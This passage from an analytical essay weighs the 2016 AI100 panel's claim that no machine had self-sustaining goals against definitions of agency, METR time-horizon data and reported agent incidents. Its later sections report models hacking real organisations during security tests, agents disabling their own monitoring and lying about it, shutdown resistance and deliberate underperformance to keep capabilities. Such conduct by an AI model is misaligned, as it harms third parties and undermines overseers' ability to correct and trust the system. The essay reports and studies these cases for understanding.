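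Brooks deserves credit for scorecards that make his mistakes easy to find, and one of his predictions about AI did well. He expected the field to agree on its next big thing after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and thought it would come from work that someone had already published. He later said this was ChatGPT and its relatives, which use a design from 2017. He has also written that things now seem likely to go even more slowly overall than he expected in 2018. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of AI forecasts and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two conclusions are less contradictory than they look, because much of Brooks's list concerns cars, robots and rockets, which have to work safely in the physical world. Agents are software, so a good record on those predictions is weak evidence about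 them. The "no earlier than" format also favours a sceptic, because such a prediction can't be proved wrong until the thing arrives.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a theory to support the defence. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguished between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the slow adoption of those products by organisations. They described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and rejected the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future.

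Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to the fear that a machine might pursue a goal to disaster. They argued that such a machine would first need power over important decisions, which organisations do not normally give a system until it has proved itself on smaller ones. A machine that took its instructions too literally would probably fail at those first. Their argument does not require denying that machines could pursue goals, because they think the power people give a machine matters more. It therefore supports the panel's assurance that there was no cause for alarm much more than it supports the forecast that such machines were unlikely.

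Narayanan has since developed the point about choice. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI has no internal logic that favours automating human work, and that it can develop in several directions, including tools that make people and teams more capable. They attribute the present bias towards automation partly to economic incentives and partly to the culture of computer science. If they are right, machines with lasting goals would appear only if companies decided to build them. This supports the AI100 panel's picture of AI as something people construct with care, but it also means that the panel's forecast depended on commercial decisions, about which computer scientists have no special knowledge.

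Even the third AI100 panel gives some support to the normal-technology view. Constantin reports that the panel found no economic effect from AI so far, either in economy-wide statistics or in the returns of individual companies. The panel wrote that AI is "not yet paying its way". The first panel had also expected techniques to advance gradually, with extra data or computing power occasionally producing a dramatic new application. That resembles Rahwan's account of the past few years, in which researchers found they could get qualitatively new abilities by enlarging what they already had.

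The defence works better for the literal wording of the 2016 sentence than for the message readers took from it. Few members of the public would have thought that "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" left room for software that spends a day breaking a large task into parts and carrying them out. The normal-technology argument also depends on institutions withholding power from systems that have not been shown to merit it, which is more doubtful when companies are racing each other.

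### Too vague to be wrong

Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for decades that forecasters escape judgement by leaving out numbers and dates. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss an open letter sent in November 2010 to Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. Economists and commentators warned in it that the central bank's plan to buy bonds risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low, but when Bloomberg asked the signatories about the letter in 2014, none of those who replied admitted to a mistake. Tetlock and Gardner thought the letter looked wrong but could not be proved wrong, because the signatories had not said how much inflation they expected or by when, and a risk can exist even if the harm never happens.

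The AI100 sentence has the same gaps, and its outcome is also harder to measure. Statistical agencies measure inflation every month, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a machine's goals sustain themselves. Even with a settled definition, the sentence would still lack a deadline and a probability. If a machine that everybody accepted as having its own long-term goals had appeared in 2019, the panel could have answered that "not likely" is different from "impossible". Tetlock and Gardner warn against judging a forecast by a single outcome, so they would have had to accept that answer.

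They also note that people make forecasts for reasons other than accuracy, such as to persuade, entertain or comfort. A forecast doesn't have to be testable to comfort people. The AI100 panel wanted to correct fears that it considered unrealistic, and "not likely in the near future" was enough for that. But the vagueness is odd for a project whose founder had listed the accuracy of past predictions among its topics.

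Optimists about AI also use loose language. The HuffPost essay quotes Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, who said in the 1950s that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. On a strict view he was wrong for well over half a century, but an admirer could say that the prediction was only slow to come true, since "visible future" sets no date.

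For comparison, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains numerical predictions for particular dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work after less than a year. They estimated the pace of progress on each quantity relative to the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted one. By July 2026, new data had moved their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

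Scoring the forecasts numerically still required judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had moved at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they considered a worse guide. They were also grading their own work, and for many qualitative predictions they had to decide what counted as being on pace. Still, the disagreement is only over whether progress moved at about 60% or 80% of the expected speed, and all sides can agree that it was slower than the scenario predicted. Nobody can narrow down the AI100 panel's error in this way.

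The complaint that the panels were vague is strongest against the sentence about goals, where every important term is loose. Some of their other statements were more specific. The White House forecast about general AI has a date, October 2036, although it puts the probability only as "very unlikely". The AI100 panel's statement that every application needed years of focused research was specific enough to check, and it is no longer true.

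This verdict is still a criticism of the panels. If their claims were too vague to be wrong, they can't be counted as right either, and an official who felt reassured in 2016 was relying on a sentence that ruled out very little. Some would reply that this is too strict, because ordinary readers do get information from words like "not likely", and a scorer can check whether the result changes under other reasonable readings.

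### What divides the verdicts

Much of the disagreement is about what a goal is. In November 2026, AIhub (2026) asked several AI researchers whether it made sense to speak of "rogue agents", after an OpenAI model had tried to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought such models were rogue "in some sense". He compared them to a program that damages a file system before anyone can stop it, and to old computer viruses that still survive on the internet. In Dietterich's sense, a machine can be rogue without having any goal of its own. A defender of the AI100 panel could accept this and still hold that the panel's 2016 sentence was correct. Russell could agree on both points, but he would conclude that the sentence was about the wrong thing.

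People also disagree about how long agents keep working without new instructions, whether they ever try to avoid being stopped, and whether they adopt aims that nobody gave them. The defence based on the panel's wording is easy to maintain if agents reliably drop a task when told to, but much harder if some of them protect an objective against the people who set it.

The panels also hedged, so the verdict depends on when the "near future" ends and whether "not likely" meant a 2% or a 40% chance.

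The last disagreement is over what the panels could have known. Rahwan told hpd that AI researchers used to think more intelligent machines would require new scientific insights, and that the power of scaling surprised them. AI100's 2016 panel has a good excuse for sharing that belief, because the two papers the 2021 panel cited to show that performance improved in a regular way as models and data grew appeared in 2017 and 2020. Yet even the 2021 panel thought that machines would probably need to combine statistical learning with symbolic reasoning, the older approach based on logic, before they could generalise robustly. The 2016 panel's excuse applies only to its views on when more intelligent machines would arrive. It needed no data on scaling to see that a superhuman machine might be physically possible, or that a robot sent for coffee might have a reason to keep itself switched on.

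## What would count as a machine with its own long-term goals

The AI100 panel's phrase "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" has four parts to check separately. Each part has a weak reading that quite simple devices satisfy and a strong reading that perhaps no machine satisfies.

| Part | Weak reading | What would satisfy it | Strong reading | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
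| Goal | Assuming an aim helps people predict the system | Predictions based on the aim beat random guesses | The system acts as it does because of the results | It changes its actions when their effects change |
| Long-term | It pursues one outcome for months | Records show the same target throughout | It works now towards a result months away | It accepts a cost today that pays off only months later |
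| Self-sustaining | It continues without a person renewing the goal | The operator says nothing and it carries on | It keeps the goal against a person's wishes | The operator cancels the goal, and it carries on or restores the goal |
| Intent | It compares predicted results before acting | Its plans or internal records show the comparison | It really wants the result, or it chose the goal itself | For wanting, no agreed test; for choosing, a goal that nobody supplied |

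Three machines help show how much these readings differ. The first is a thermostat that switches a heater on below 20°C and off above it. The second is a chess program like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching possible moves and evaluating the resulting positions. The third is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. Its user asks it to make a shop's checkout page load in under a second, then goes to bed.

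### Three accounts of having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we may credit a system with goals and beliefs whenever doing so helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. It helps only a little with a thermostat, because we can predict every click just as well from its simple wiring diagram. It helps a great deal with a chess program, because nobody can follow all the positions the program searches, but any decent player can guess that it will take an undefended queen. Similarly, a coding agent's user can expect it to try again if its first attempt fails, but could never work that out from the billions of numbers inside the model.

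A description of this kind can also fit by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

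Their main example is a mouse on an icy square with another square on either side. The mouse chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should then choose left. If it still chooses right, the cheese was probably not the reason.

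The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends.

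Chess programs are harder to classify. Suppose bishops start to move like rooks. A program that searches ahead will choose different moves as soon as somebody gives it the new rules, though it is debatable whether this informs the program or rebuilds it. A trained network that picks moves without searching will keep playing as before. The coding agent passes more clearly, even though its training is over too. If compressing the images makes the checkout page slower, a competent agent will measure the loading time and undo the change.

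MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They begin with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that scores outcomes. For each level of success at that goal, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one, without assuming anything else about the system. They then choose the prediction that best fits what the system does, and measure how much better it is than guessing. For one decision with *n* options, the measure is

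average of [ln(probability the goal-based prediction gave to the chosen action) − ln(1/*n*)].

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" applies its measure to a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing between two options gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

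The measure adds up the scores for a series of decisions, so it does not rank machines by sophistication. If the thermostat decides once a minute and always makes the single best choice, it scores 0.69 each time, or about 1,000 in a day. A chess program choosing among 30 legal moves can score at most ln 30, or 3.4, per move, which comes to about 136 over a 40-move game. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure as the amount of evidence that behaviour gives for a goal, and a day of the thermostat's decisions gives a lot of evidence for a very simple goal. Behaviour gives less evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal in a small simulated world, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since more ways of behaving would have succeeded anyway.

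The score also depends on choosing the right outcome to measure. Any system that behaves predictably looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring the coding agent on the text it writes would be pointless. Loading time at seven the next morning is a better choice. But if the user asks for something else the following night, loading time will no longer seem to be the agent's goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a scorer must therefore include the instruction in the target, which makes the goal something like "whatever the user asked for".

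One of their theorems makes the strong reading of "long-term" easier to test. If today's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, then a system that is goal-directed towards next week's outcome must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state. An observer can therefore look for signs of a distant goal without waiting months, although the signs won't show how distant it is. The method is limited in practice because it requires running different policies in the system's environment, and the published experiments used a grid of forty squares.

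### Degrees of agency

Other researchers have avoided drawing a line between agents and everything else. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- underspecification, meaning that the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, meaning that it affects the world without a person in between
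- goal-directedness, meaning that it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions depend on one another over time or that it predicts far ahead.

*The AI Agent Index* (2025) attributes the new risks of AI agents to the same four properties. The thermostat has a measurable objective and acts directly on the heater, but it follows a fixed instruction for every temperature and never plans. The chess program plans and works out its own route to checkmate, but its moves affect only a board. The coding agent has all four properties to a considerable degree. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, meaning the ability to run without an operator. They do not count factory robots as agents, even though many run without an operator for long periods.

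Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its environment and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. They do not require a system to have humanlike mental states. AlphaGo, which can stand in for the chess program, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that they rate with tools attached, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. It scores higher than AlphaGo on the last three because it can act on more of the world, break large goals into parts and handle more kinds of task.

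A system at the top of the goal-complexity scale can generate its own goals without limit. Neither of these systems reaches that level, and neither do the chatbot and the self-driving car that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate. They add that many language models have only episodic memory, which severely limits the models' ability to pursue long-term goals. Agents that keep notes partly overcome this limit.

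Neither framework has a scale for whether a system keeps a goal after someone tries to withdraw it, which is the strong reading of "self-sustaining". The closest is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of autonomy, at which people lose control of the system. But a system can need no supervision and still stop when asked. High scores on all eight scales therefore would not show whether an agent had met the panel's condition.

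### What the panel must have meant

On the weak readings, the panel's claim that no such machine existed was false when it was written. A thermostat set to 20°C in 1996 could still have been holding the room at that temperature in 2016. It would have kept a goal for twenty years without anyone renewing it, but it would have lacked intent, even in the weak sense, because thermostats don't compare possible results. Chess programs did compare them, but their goal ended with each game. Some industrial controllers had both weak intent and a long-term, self-sustaining goal. Oil refineries had used model predictive control since the 1980s, in which software repeatedly simulates the effects of possible settings and picks those that keep the plant near its targets, and such a controller can run for months.

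The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel used the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's definition of intelligence as what lets something function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". It also put thermostats, cruise control and Go-playing programs on a spectrum of intelligence with calculators and human brains, so it can hardly have meant that no machine had a goal, even in the sense that a thermostat has one.

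Two of its members had already written about what they thought was missing. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks wrote that deep learning does not help give a machine "intent", or any overarching goals or "wants". Yet he also called the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, perhaps the robot with the most "volition and intention" in the world. It came out on schedule, found its way around moved furniture and circled over dirty patches until they were clean. But in a video quoted by The Robot Report, he said that no existing AI system had "any intentionality". Brooks seems to have used these words in both a weak and a strong sense, which is easy to do in conversation but causes problems in a forecast.

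Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, put more weight on where goals come from. According to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared the idea of AI acting "for its own purposes" to a calculator starting to make its own calculations. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, he called AlphaGo a narrowly intelligent savant that was not autonomous and did not even know it had won. Brooks and Etzioni were only two of seventeen members, so their views don't show what the others thought they were signing, but both suggest a strong reading of at least "intent".

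The strongest reading of the panel's sentence comes from the philosopher John Searle, who was not on the panel. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes him in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) as saying that computers have, literally speaking, "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view a motive is real only if consciousness lies behind it. If the panel meant this, no record of a machine's behaviour could have proved it wrong, and the public could learn nothing from its sentence about what machines would do.

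The standard for what counts as a goal could also change. The panel itself described how AI loses credit for its successes, recalling that people dismissed Deep Blue as "brute force methods" after it won. If people likewise stop calling something a real goal once a machine has it, the panel's sentence will stay true no matter how machines behave.

### Whose goal it is

When a user asks a coding agent for a faster checkout page, one can object that the goal belongs to the user, who supplied it. Chan and colleagues similarly describe agents as getting their goals from "operators or designers" and acting for people roughly as an employee acts for an employer. They also insist that people remain responsible for any harm.

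Few agents of any kind chose their first goals. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, define an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment, over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda". They count an agenda as the agent's own whether it came from evolution, as in animals, or from a designer, as in software. Someone who thinks that an assigned goal can never be a machine's own has to explain why a dog's evolved drive to eat is the dog's own.

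A defender of the objection can answer that people, at least, can reject what evolution gave them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a philosophical tradition that treats this ability as the mark of a higher kind of agency. A dog eats when it is hungry, while a person can ask why they eat under stress and decide to stop. On this view, a coding agent would have a goal of its own once it could examine the goal it had received and keep or drop it for its own reasons. This standard is coherent but demanding, and it is much more relevant to the panel's word "intent" than to "self-sustaining".

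"Own" can also refer to a system's knowledge. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on AI agents, takes up a test from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. By this test, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it has learned. AlphaGo does well because it learned much of its play for itself, but DeepMind still gave it the objective of winning.

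The panel wrote "self-sustaining", which describes how a goal lasts, rather than "self-generated", which would describe where it comes from. Franklin and Graesser treat these as separate matters. A payroll program fails their test of continuity because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. A software agent usually runs until it stops itself, and they warned that one moving between computers on the internet might be "beyond calling back by the user". Such a program would have an assigned goal that its user could no longer withdraw. Conversely, a game character could choose its own objectives without prompting but replace them every minute.

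A machine can also acquire a goal that nobody assigned while doing exactly what somebody asked. Russell's coffee robot, for example, has a reason to stay switched on because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

The objection is stronger for simple machines. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If the heater changes, the engineer adapts the thermostat to it, so the thermostat's goal can reasonably be described as the engineer's. The coding agent adapts by itself while its user sleeps, so the user explains less of what it does.

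Persistence, unlike ownership, is fairly easy to test. If the agent works until seven in the morning without hearing from its user, its goal has sustained itself in the weak sense, though only for nine hours. To test the strong sense, the user could send a message at three in the morning cancelling the job. The agent meets the strong reading only if it reads the message and carries on, or restarts the job later. It can meet this reading even though the goal came from the user.

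## What AI agents did between 2023 and 2026

The first language-model agents to reach a wide audience were simple loops. Auto-GPT, a free program released in spring 2023, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a plan, carry out one step with a tool such as web search, read the result and choose the next step. It often got stuck repeating the same steps. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser. During that year several companies sold coding agents that could edit a project's files, run its tests and fix what failed.

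By 2026 people were running several agents at once, and some products had one agent split a job among others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions. It also announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

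Most other organisations adopted agents more slowly. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, 88% of organisations used AI in some form, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% had deployed agents. The report also found that agents' best success rate on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, rose quickly from about 12% to about 66%. People manage about 72%.

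### Measuring tasks in human hours

A percentage on a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models can do nearly all of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
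2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, then checks suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

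The curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and *b* is 1 (a round number chosen for the arithmetic). It would then have an 80% chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour one.

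In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. By the end of that year Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed with one of the method's researchers in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR then began to run out of hard tasks. Most tasks in the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR built a harder set of tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months, according to METR's January 2026 revision.

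METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to about 62 hours. The doubling time could also change if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test.

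METR warns that its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon has not necessarily worked on anything for 27 hours. The horizon does give some evidence about planning, because METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems, which a thousand people could share, as a thousand-hour task. Its long tasks are jobs such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that finishes such a job has made many interdependent decisions in pursuit of one result.

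### Untidy work

Real jobs rarely come with a program that checks the answer. METR's November update added some tasks that need judgement, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results. In one task, models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR had only a few such tasks, and that most of the human completion times in the new set were estimates.

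OpenAI's figures for its own research show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve a model to users.

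With the formula above and *b* set to 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would finish 90% of three-hour tasks, about twice the rate that OpenAI observed. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of tasks differ and OpenAI's staff did not necessarily use the model with the longest horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a more elaborate comparison, asking how long a task could be if an agent had to succeed 80% of the time. Naam found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. The extrapolation relied on a general index of AI capability, which may not be the right one to use, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for any agent. Naam lists both objections among the replies from critics. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra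 at real work?*, reached a compatible result by a simpler method. Hong gave six models, including two of the strongest, real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

These shortfalls matter more for forecasts about jobs than for the AI100 sentence, because an agent that fails at half its projects might still have aims, just as a person would. The failures are evidence against the idea that companies can already leave agents alone with open-ended work for months.

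### Keeping to a goal

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use their full ability on a task. They measured how well a model did each part of a task alone, then used the results to predict how well it would do the whole task if it used its full ability. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did worse than predicted. A model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts made only a moderate difference. This is direct evidence that language models are goal-directed to a degree, and that in 2025 they were less so than their abilities allowed.

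Agents can also lose track of their goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, tested whether agents given an explicit goal would keep to it under pressure from competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments, equal to about 75,000 words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the text as the text got longer, so the models seem to have lost track of their goals more than they replaced them with others. An agent with this weakness needs someone to remind it of its goal, which is nearly the opposite of having a self-sustaining goal.

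Developers have since trained models specifically for long jobs. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training an agent on long interactions. It also includes a score on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model GLM-5 started with $500 and finished with $4,432. The test rewards planning across months because a model has to buy stock weeks before selling it, but the simulated months pass much faster than real ones. Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.1, repeatedly plans, acts and checks its results until it judges the job complete, sometimes making thousands of tool calls.

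Nobody has published a comparable experiment in which an agent pursued one outcome for several months of real time. A company can keep an agent on the same job that long by restarting it every morning with its notes from the day before. If a timer does the restarting, no person renews the goal, but the agent's persistence is due at least as much to the timer as to the model.

### Break-ins during security tests

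The most closely studied long runs are ones that went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic at first thought the causes were mainly operational, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Two months later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised that account and added a fourth incident.

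In each test the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The four incidents involved seven runs by four models, and each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human intervention. Anthropic now considers the models' behaviour misaligned. They interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and pursued the task recklessly, even when this could harm others.

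To find out what had driven the models, Anthropic restarted them from points partway through the record and altered the evidence in front of them. The results differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5, which had released harmful software that outside systems then installed, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
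- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. Once Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An unreleased research model had wrongly concluded that it was working on a copy of the whole internet. When it realised its mistake it stopped at once. This may have been luck, because in most of the reruns it kept attacking.

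These experiments resemble the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which a system with a goal acts differently when the effects of its actions change. For Mythos 5, the edits changed what the attack would do to outsiders but not whether it would produce the secret text. A system whose only goal was to get the text would behave much as Mythos 5 did. Opus 4.7 acted more like an employee who also aims to stay within what the employer permits, although it rarely checked what was permitted.

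Considerable evidence supports the benign reading. People had instructed these models to attack something, told them it was an exercise and removed the safeguards included in the released products. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. A model committed to a goal would probably not have tried to abandon it. Such cases were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access and found no others as serious, though the search was not designed to find every kind of misbehaviour.

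Two findings weaken the reassurance. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, so its statements about its own beliefs are poor evidence of why it acted as it did. The behaviour was also easy to reproduce. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, though it has given METR access to the records and to its staff for an independent investigation.

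### Agents that got round controls

OpenAI began publishing similar cases under a new disclosure policy in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported that one agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". Four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data, followed in October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but it took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a new internal process for reporting such problems, so the number of known cases may rise even if agents behave no worse.

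Two further cases from October bear more directly on whether agents accept control. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Russell's coffee robot example suggests how persistence alone could lead an agent to do this. If monitoring slows a task down, an agent that is good at removing obstacles has a reason to remove the monitoring, even if the task came from a user and the agent wants nothing for itself. The false denial is harder to explain this way. It may have been a factual error of the kind language models often make or an attempt to avoid correction, and the outcome looks the same either way.

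Researchers have also tested how models react to attempts to stop them. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the problems, even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. One model interfered 97% of the time in one set-up. The rates varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions, which suggests that much of the behaviour came from ambiguity about which instruction took priority, or from training that rewards finished work. Still, the experiment is close to the test for a self-sustaining goal in the strong sense, which is whether the machine carries on when a person tries to end the task.

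Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes a subtler form of resistance. In some tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 deliberately did badly so that nobody would remove capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. GPT-5 devised this plan itself, though the testers had supplied the goal and much of the pressure. The goals they wrote into its instructions strongly influenced whether it deceived at all, and it deceived less often than its predecessor, o3.

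The clearest case of a model looking beyond its current task was unprompted. Apollo Research (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, reported that a later Z.ai model occasionally reasoned about how its actions during training would affect the models that training produced. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a model that understands this could choose its actions to preserve a trait. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals equally well. A goal preserved this way would persist across tasks without anyone having to renew it. However, Apollo observed the reasoning only occasionally, and the reasoning alone does not show that a model can carry out such a plan.

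All of this evidence relies partly on the reasoning that models write out before they act, which is the closest thing available to a record of intent but can be hard to interpret. Researchers at OpenAI found that, late in one kind of training, a model could reason so elaborately about what its testers wanted that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. In one type of case, a model correctly recognised a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concluded that the test rewarded obedience. The model showed intent in the weak sense, because it compared the likely results of its choices, but it misjudged those results.

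### The four parts of the panel's phrase

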